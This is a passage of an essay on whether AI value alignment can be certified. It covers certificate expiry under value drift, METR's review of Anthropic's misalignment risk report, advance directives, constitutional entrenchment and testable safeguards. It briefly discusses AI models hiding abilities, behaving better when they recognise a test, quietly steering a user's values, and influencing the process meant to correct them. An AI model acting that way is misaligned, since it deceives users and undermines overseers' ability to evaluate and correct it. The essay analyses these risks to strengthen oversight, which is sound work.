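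These are worst-case results, as Großmann says, and they do not show that any particular system is hard to check. Drawing up a school timetable is also NP-hard in general, but schools do it every year. Yao explicitly assumes that a system is safe only if someone has proved it harmless on every possible input. His conclusion that no AI can ever be a safety-critical system in the engineering sense does not follow. If an AI can only open and close a valve, and a simple controller blocks every dangerous setting, an issuer can certify the combination however complicated the AI's reasoning is.

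A limited certificate may cover much less than its readers assume. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a certificate for how sensitive a language model's numerical representation of a text is to edits. The certificate is reliable whenever its condition holds. In tests, the condition held for 98 to 100% of long paragraphs but only 20 to 30% of short queries written to cause trouble. An issuer would therefore need to publish how often a certificate's condition holds, especially in the cases people worry about most.

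Gumbau Mezquita's result about change is more useful to an issuer. He proves that no algorithm can determine in general whether a certified property will still hold after a system next modifies itself. An issuer can still certify one version and require a new proof before each modification, though this slows the system's development.

Even a perfect check of an AI's program could not establish whether the AI will change its users' values, because that also depends on the users.

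### Why behaviour does not reveal values

To certify that a system fits people's values, an issuer must find out what those values are. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot reveal them, even to an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation. In their model, a reward function R represents what the person values, and a planner p turns those values into conduct. The observer sees only the result:

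behaviour = p(R)

Many combinations of p and R produce the same behaviour. Suppose a woman eats dessert every evening. She may love sweet things and act on that, or she may care more about her health but have little self-control. She could even hate dessert and always do the opposite of what she wants, because reversing both p and R leaves her behaviour unchanged.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data, as scientists often do, does not solve the problem, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as the sensible ones. One is that the woman values doing exactly whatever she does, which takes hardly any longer to describe than her behaviour. Asking her does not solve the problem either, because her answer is more behaviour, and an observer must decide how it relates to her values.

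In everyday life people understand each other fairly well because they share assumptions about how values lead to behaviour, such as that someone who winces dislikes the taste. An issuer can use such assumptions but should state them, because it cannot test them by observing behaviour and its verdict may depend on them. For example, an issuer who assumes that people do what they value would approve of an AI that kept ordering the woman dessert, while one who trusts what she says the next morning might not.

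### When deployment moves the target

Suppose an issuer knew exactly what people value today and could prove that an AI fits those values. Once people started using the AI, it might change the values it was supposed to fit. Großmann calls this performative target shift, a term he bases on research into predictions that affect what they predict. His example is that widespread contact with AI might gradually make people more accepting of AI agency. (The targets that Carroll and colleagues compare are different answers to what an AI should aim at when this happens.)

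Lift certificates also expire, because the cable wears with use, but riding in the lift does not change the standard the inspector applies. An AI system could behave exactly as it did when it was tested and still fail a year later because its users' values had changed.

### Calculating an expiry date

How long a certificate can last depends on how fast values move. The following numbers are invented. Suppose the issuer measures distance as the share of the 45 pairs of Schwartz's values that the AI and its users rank differently. On the day of the test the distance is 0.1, and the certificate tolerates up to 0.3. If users' values move by at most 0.05 a year, the worst case after t years is:

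distance = 0.1 + 0.05 × t

This reaches 0.3 after four years. In general, the time a certificate can last is the tolerance minus the starting distance, divided by the fastest possible rate of change.

| Fastest change in users' values | Largest possible distance after one year | How long the certificate lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 a year | 0.15 | 4 years |
| 0.2 a year, because of the AI | 0.3 | 1 year |
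| No known limit | Unknown | No date can be given |

An issuer who used the rate from before the AI was introduced would therefore set the expiry date three years too late. Repeated surveys provide such rates, but mostly for people who lived without these systems, and trials of conversation with AI have followed people for only a few weeks. Neither establishes an upper limit on how fast a much more capable AI could change people's values. Frequent retesting can partly make up for this if values don't change too much between tests.

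Measurement error shortens the period further. If the starting distance of 0.1 could really be 0.15, the certificate lasts three years at the slower rate and nine months at the faster one.

An issuer can't certify an AI and its users separately and assume that the pair is safe, because both can change. Suppose the AI's developer proves that an update moves the AI by at most 0.15 if users stay the same, and a survey team shows that users move by at most 0.15 if the AI stays the same. Either change alone leaves the distance at 0.25 or less, which is within the tolerance, but together they could raise it to 0.4. *CAGE* (2026), a paper about AI agents that use software tools, proves that two certificates of this kind can each be valid while the combined change is unsafe.

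The calculation also assumes that the danger is a growing distance between users' values and the AI's, but users' values might move towards the AI's, as with Tom, whose AI adviser favoured his work plans. An issuer who measured only distance would record this change as an improvement. To detect it, the issuer would also need a baseline of similar people who had not used the AI.

The choice of distance measure is a value judgement. Counting pairs gives a disagreement about hedonism and stimulation the same weight as one about benevolence and power, though many people would mind the second much more. If the issuer gave some pairs extra weight, the starting distance might be 0.2 instead of 0.1, and the certificate would last two years at the slower rate instead of four. Großmann describes a similar choice in work on removing bias from language software, where researchers deleted the association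 between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". They had to judge which associations were harmful stereotypes because mathematics alone could not determine this.

### An audit where the target is not in dispute

Hardly anyone wants an AI system to cause a catastrophe, so assessments of that risk show how much assurance people can get when they agree on the goal. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment (behaviour or aims that their developer did not intend). Among other claims, it argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

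In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

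Assurance based on models' limited abilities weakens as models improve. Anthropic acknowledges, as one limitation of its argument, that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company rated this risk "very low" in February and raised it to "low" about six months later, in August.

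The reviewers' access was also limited. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. METR had much wider access for another study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. That is understandable, but the redactions prevent outsiders from fully checking METR's reasoning. The companion study, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed one of Anthropic's early warning thresholds.

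Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk of verification. She says AI companies' claims about losing control of their systems are too imprecise for anyone to confirm or refute, and uncertainty about AI progress makes it hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more concrete evidence first. Her argument seems right for influence on values too, where even basic measurements over a year of use are missing.

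More testing can justify greater confidence in an AI, but it cannot rule out failures. If an AI passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, an issuer can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about one in 1,000 conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that could still mean almost 100,000 failures daily. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble ordinary use and that the AI does not behave better when it recognises a test. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) therefore recommends treating a safety claim as a conjecture that must survive severe tests. If a system passes 99.9% of its tests, researchers learn more from the 0.1% that it fails.

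### The case for partial and temporary claims

Certificates can still be useful despite these limits. For example, a certificate might state that, on a published measure, one version of an AI tutor changed pupils' values no more than human tutors did over one term. It would not cover the next version or the effects ten years later, but it would give a school choosing a tutor more to go on than the maker's word, and it would name someone accountable for the claim.

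AI risk assessors already limit their claims in this way. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers one month at four AI companies. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a claim that Anthropic made about two models and extended to later models only within a stated scope. Großmann prefers continuous monitoring to one-time certification, but the two can work together if monitoring can lead to a certificate being withdrawn before it expires.

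People may read "certified" as "safe", so an issuer would have to state prominently what the certificate does not cover. Withdrawing a certificate is also a weaker remedy for values than for software, because it can stop people from using the AI, but the AI's effect on their values may remain, as the fine's effect did in Haifa. If an issuer has reason to expect a lasting change, it should set the expiry date well before the calculated limit.

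## Institutions that bind people whose values change

Some institutions already rely on promises that have to outlast changes in people's values. A patient signs care instructions for a time when she may want something else, and a parliament adopts a constitution that will bind people not yet born. These arrangements show which promises can survive such changes and where they fail, even though nobody certifies the values of the patient or the citizens.

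### Advance directives in dementia

An advance directive records which treatments a person wants or refuses if she later becomes unable to decide. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defends following a directive even when the patient now seems happy. He describes Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who repeatedly paints the same picture and appears very content. Suppose she had signed a directive years earlier refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness, and she now has pneumonia. Dworkin distinguishes experiential interests, such as the pleasure of painting, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. In his view, autonomy protects people's capacity to shape their lives by their own convictions. Margo has lost that capacity, so doctors who treat her despite her earlier refusal would violate her autonomy, though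 he accepts that they might have other good reasons to do so.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that Margo's present pleasures should count for more. People who sign directives usually know little about what dementia would be like for them, and not everyone cares about the shape of their life as a whole. The "end of history" experiments support her point about limited foresight. Dworkin could answer that doctors respect competent patients' refusals of treatment even when those patients are poorly informed. But unlike Margo, a competent patient can still change her mind when she learns more.

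Dutch courts decided a harder case. In 2016 a doctor ended the life of a 74-year-old nursing-home resident with advanced dementia who had requested euthanasia in writing in 2012 and 2015. According to a summary by Pans (2022), the woman was confused, angry and anxious, wandered at night, and sometimes wanted to die and sometimes did not. The doctor had not discussed death with her and secretly put a sedative in her coffee. She sat up during the injection, which may have been resistance or a startle reflex. Her 2012 request asked for euthanasia once she could no longer live at home with her husband but was still somewhat competent. By 2016 she was living in the nursing home and was no longer competent.

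In April 2020 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands ruled that a doctor may grant a written request for euthanasia from a patient with advanced dementia. Disciplinary judges had thought that the wording of the woman's request in this case left no room for interpretation. The court disagreed because doctors may also infer a patient's intentions from other circumstances (*Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia*). The ruling clarified the law but did not change the outcome for the doctor.

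The patient's present state still matters in two ways. According to the law firm VBK (2020), if her behaviour does not fit the request, the doctor may have to conclude that her condition is not the one she had foreseen. She must also be suffering unbearably, with no prospect of improvement. In *Kardinaal Eijk reageert op uitspraak Hoge Raad over euthanasie bij demente vrouw*, Eijk objects on behalf of the Dutch bishops that a declaration signed four years earlier may no longer express the patient's will. The objection has some force, but it overlooks her 2015 revision of the request, and the Dutch government told parliament that her doctors had considered her competent at that time.

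Dutch law therefore gives a person's earlier wishes more power over some decisions than over others. Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno (2025), in *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*, report that written refusals of ordinary medical treatment have been binding since 1995. An earlier written refusal from Margo could have obliged Dutch doctors to withhold antibiotics even though she was now content, but they could not lawfully have given her euthanasia, because she was not suffering. Even when a patient is suffering, a written request for euthanasia only permits a doctor to act. A second, independent doctor must agree that the case meets the legal criteria, and a committee reviews it afterwards.

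### Self-binding contracts in bipolar disorder

In a manic episode, a man may spend his savings and refuse the treatment he would normally want. A self-binding directive lets him consent in advance to being treated even if he later refuses. People also call it a Ulysses contract, after Homer's hero, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and not to release him when he begged.

The Netherlands has had a law on these directives since 2008. Gloeckler and colleagues report that the patient must state when treatment should begin, what it should include, how long it may last and how long the directive is valid. An independent physician must find him competent when he writes it. A relative may be the first to notice the warning signs, but a judge must authorise the treatment, and a second, independent psychiatrist must review the case. The patient must meet the same conditions to revoke the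 directive as to make it, so he cannot cancel it while mania has impaired his judgement.

Germany has no equivalent. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023) explains that patients there cannot set their own criteria for compulsory treatment. They can refuse treatment in advance and revoke that refusal without any formality. Gloeckler and colleagues think it makes sense for revoking to be this easy, because a mistaken refusal can be very dangerous, while revoking it only lets the person accept care. How hard it should be to undo a commitment can therefore depend on whether wrongly keeping it or wrongly undoing it would be worse.

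Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) analysed comments from 565 British people with bipolar disorder, 82% of whom supported self-binding directives, in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*. Most supporters said illness distorted their thinking, and one wrote, "It is my well views and opinions that should be acted upon." Of the 65 people who rejected the idea, 26 said their thinking when unwell was valid. Only about 6% of those invited completed the survey, and two thirds of the 565 had never experienced compulsory detention, so for most the question was hypothetical.

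There is much less evidence from people who have these directives. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with thirteen professionals and seven Dutch patients who had one. Several patients said their directive gave them more control. One had improved hers after each episode, as she learned which medicines suited her. Another was bitter that psychiatrists had not given him the drug he had specified, probably because it does not treat psychosis. The researchers found the patients through their clinicians, and three of the patients worked in mental health care, so the group probably viewed the system more favourably than most patients would.

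The main failures were practical. One patient had used her directive to ask for medication immediately on admission, but the ward didn't learn of the directive for a week. A judge's authorisation can take more than four weeks, while a crisis can develop within days. Van Melle and colleagues support a procedure in which the judge would hear the patient and decide within 24 hours.

These directives work better than directives in dementia, partly because the people who wrote them usually recover and can say whether they helped. They also avoid most of the conflict between earlier and later values, because doctors override a refusal only when they think the patient has lost the capacity to decide by his own values. A patient who calmly came to prefer a riskier life could revoke the directive. Parfit's nobleman could have revoked one too, since he was thinking clearly when he changed his mind.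 The law therefore offers little precedent for holding competent people to values they have abandoned.

### A protected core in a constitution

Constitutions bind competent people who disagree with them. The German parliament can amend most of the constitution, the Basic Law, with the support of two thirds of the members of the Bundestag and two thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, which represents the federal states. It has done so more than sixty times since 1949. Article 79(3), the "eternity clause", forbids amendments that affect the division of the country into states, the states' part in making laws, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity, democracy and the rule of law.

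The protected core is small, and its limits depend on interpretation. In 2004 the Federal Constitutional Court considered an amendment allowing police to bug private homes. The majority held that the amendment was compatible with human dignity but struck down much of the law implementing it. Two judges thought the amendment was void. Article 146 also provides for a new constitution freely adopted by the German people, and scholars disagree about whether the eternity clause would limit that constitution.

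The clause bars any majority from lawfully abolishing democracy by amending the Basic Law, but it does not guarantee that Germans will continue to value democracy, and it works only while enough judges, officials and citizens accept it. Entrenching only a small core also leaves room to correct mistakes. West Germany punished sex between adult men until 1969. If the drafters of 1949 had entrenched the sexual morality of their time, later generations could not have changed it by ordinary means.

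An AI company could adopt a similar structure, leaving most of a system's rules open to revision and protecting a few, such as the user's right to leave. Somebody would still have to choose the protected rules and interpret them. In Germany, a court outside the government's control interprets them, so a company that interpreted its own protected rules would be offering a much weaker guarantee.

### What triggers a new assessment

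Product certification, by contrast, expires. A certificate under the EU AI Act lapses after at most four or five years unless the certifying body extends it after a new assessment. Under Article 43, a provider also needs a new assessment whenever it makes a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

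This trigger covers changes to the system or its purpose, but not changes in the people who use it. Suppose a school marks essays with an AI system that rewards confident argument, and after three years the pupils care more about winning debates and less about listening. Their new values do not trigger an assessment, because neither the software nor its purpose has changed. Article 43 even allows a system that keeps learning to change along with its users without a new assessment, if its maker specified those changes in advance.

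The expiry date may not help either. For most sensitive uses, including marking schoolwork, providers assess their own systems, so no certificate exists to expire. Providers must monitor their systems after sale and correct breaches of the Act, but a change in what pupils care about is not in itself a breach.

An issuer concerned with values would also need to reassess when people change. For instance, it could reopen the assessment if a survey showed users' values changing faster than it had assumed when it calculated the expiry date.

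### Norms for each role, and a fair way to choose them

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guarantee about process that does not depend on fixed preferences. Each AI system would follow norms suited to its role, and the people it affects would negotiate those norms. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road. A general assistant would act as a good assistant ideally should, admitting uncertainty about what the user values, leaving hard choices to her and refusing to harm others. It would let her values change through exploration, reflection "or even drift", without manipulating or restricting them.

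On this view, Tom's AI adviser clearly broke the norm by quietly favouring his work plans over his family plans in a hard choice, whether or not his new priorities suit him better. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow values to change only in "normatively acceptable" ways, which leaves the dispute about which ways are acceptable unresolved. People's idea of a good assistant may also change as they get used to the assistants they have.

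If people can't agree on norms, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using norms that those people would hypothetically have agreed on, or letting each group run its own AI where this has little effect on others. Separate AIs work for recommending music but less well for shaping values, because people's values affect others when they vote and bring up children. If a system seriously harms others, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that people will at least negotiate minimum safety standards.

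A related proposal puts fair procedure first. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, rather than the true moral principles. Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, add that developers must be able to justify an AI system to everyone it affects. They think principles from a fair process can provide that justification, whereas asking the system to be "helpful, honest and harmless" does not, and also gives too little guidance. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, allow these principles to vary with local customs and the system's purpose.

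Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but objects that it only moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. For example, a town of 1,000 adults might vote on whether its schools may use an AI tutor that questions pupils' religious beliefs. If 600 adults are in favour but 200 of the 300 parents are against, the tutor is allowed when every adult has an equal vote, but not when only parents vote. Both rules can reasonably be called fair, and people will tend to prefer the one that gives the result they want.

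Moving the problem can still be progress, because people who disagree about religion may agree that nobody should stuff the ballot box or hide the tutor's test results. They can rule out many unfair processes without agreeing on the fairest one, and they can start from procedures they already accept. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (Boeglin, 2026) argues that AI developers should learn from legal duties such as loyalty, which would stop an assistant from booking a worse hotel to earn its maker a higher commission. However, the law has often been unjust, so people also need a way to correct it.

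### Keeping the rules correctable

In *Lessons from the Invention of Law*, an essay written in dialogue with Claude, Hanazawa argues that AI alignment should aim at correctability rather than correct values. Laws once permitted slavery and denied women the vote, but people could change them. The rule Hanazawa would protect above all is that nobody may eliminate correctability. Hanazawa argues that people of every outlook need correctability, because if they lose it, they also lose the means to defend their other values.

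Hanazawa admits that this is also a value judgement. Someone certain that a practice is evil may want to ban it forever, and the drafters of Germany's eternity clause deliberately made some principles impossible to amend. Correctability is still easier to defend than most fixed content, because a society that adopts it by mistake can later entrench something else, but may be unable to undo the entrenchment of the wrong thing.

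A capable AI system could also influence the process meant to correct it. Hanazawa points out that AI can select the information people see, suggest objections, help judges decide and draft new laws. The printing press and the internet each affected only part of this process. People might believe they were correcting the AI system when it was guiding them. In the town's vote, the tutor's maker might also supply the assistant that summarises the arguments for voters. That summary could determine the result even if the votes were counted honestly.

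Hanazawa would treat AI as a witness, so that people may use its evidence but it does not decide. This helps only if others can challenge the evidence, since a witness who chooses all the facts can largely determine the verdict. Hanazawa would also begin a correction when objections build up and keep returning. Waiting for objections would fail in the cases that worry Sahoo, where AI has changed people's preferences so gradually that nobody objects.

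### Safeguards that an inspector can test

People who disagree about which values are best can still test some safeguards. For example, a priest and an atheist who time how long it takes to close an account should get the same result.

| Safeguard | What an inspector could check | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | How quickly test users can leave, and whether they can take their records to a rival | People who no longer want to leave |
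| Dissent | Whether test complaints reach someone with the power to change a rule | People whom the system has made content |
| Plural sources of influence | How many users also get advice from people, or from systems with different owners and training data | Separate sources that repeat the same views |
| Independent review | Who appoints and pays the reviewers, what evidence they see, and whether they can publish without permission | Reviewers whose own standards the system has shaped |
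| Revocation | Whether the system really stops when the issuer withdraws approval in an exercise | Effects on users that remain after it stops |

The Dutch self-binding directives show why an inspector should test these safeguards in use as well as read the rules. The patient who wanted medication at once had a binding directive, but the ward staff did not know about it. A right to leave an AI system would be just as weak if leaving took four weeks and the system spent that time persuading the user to stay.

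The safeguards also need to work together. Users gain little from being able to leave if every rival uses the same underlying model, or from being able to complain if only the system's maker reads the complaints. Some users may feel no wish to do either, and independent reviewers could partly make up for this by comparing them with people who have not used the system. Relatives may help too. One of the Dutch patients recalled that her sister had seen an episode coming weeks before the professionals did, because the sister had witnessed an earlier one. An AI user could name a friend to be asked once a year whether the user seemed to have changed. The friend might simply dislike the new values, so the answer should be discussed and not treated as a final judgment.

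Choosing these safeguards still requires some agreement on values, because a monastery or a strict religious school may restrict exit and outside influence on purpose. It is enough for people to agree that a person should be able to notice an influence, question it and escape it, even if they disagree about how to live. The German rule that a refusal of treatment is easy to withdraw could guide how difficult each step should be. A user could switch an AI system off immediately and without giving a reason, but would have to wait a month and talk to someone independent before letting it choose her news, her friends or her children's lessons.
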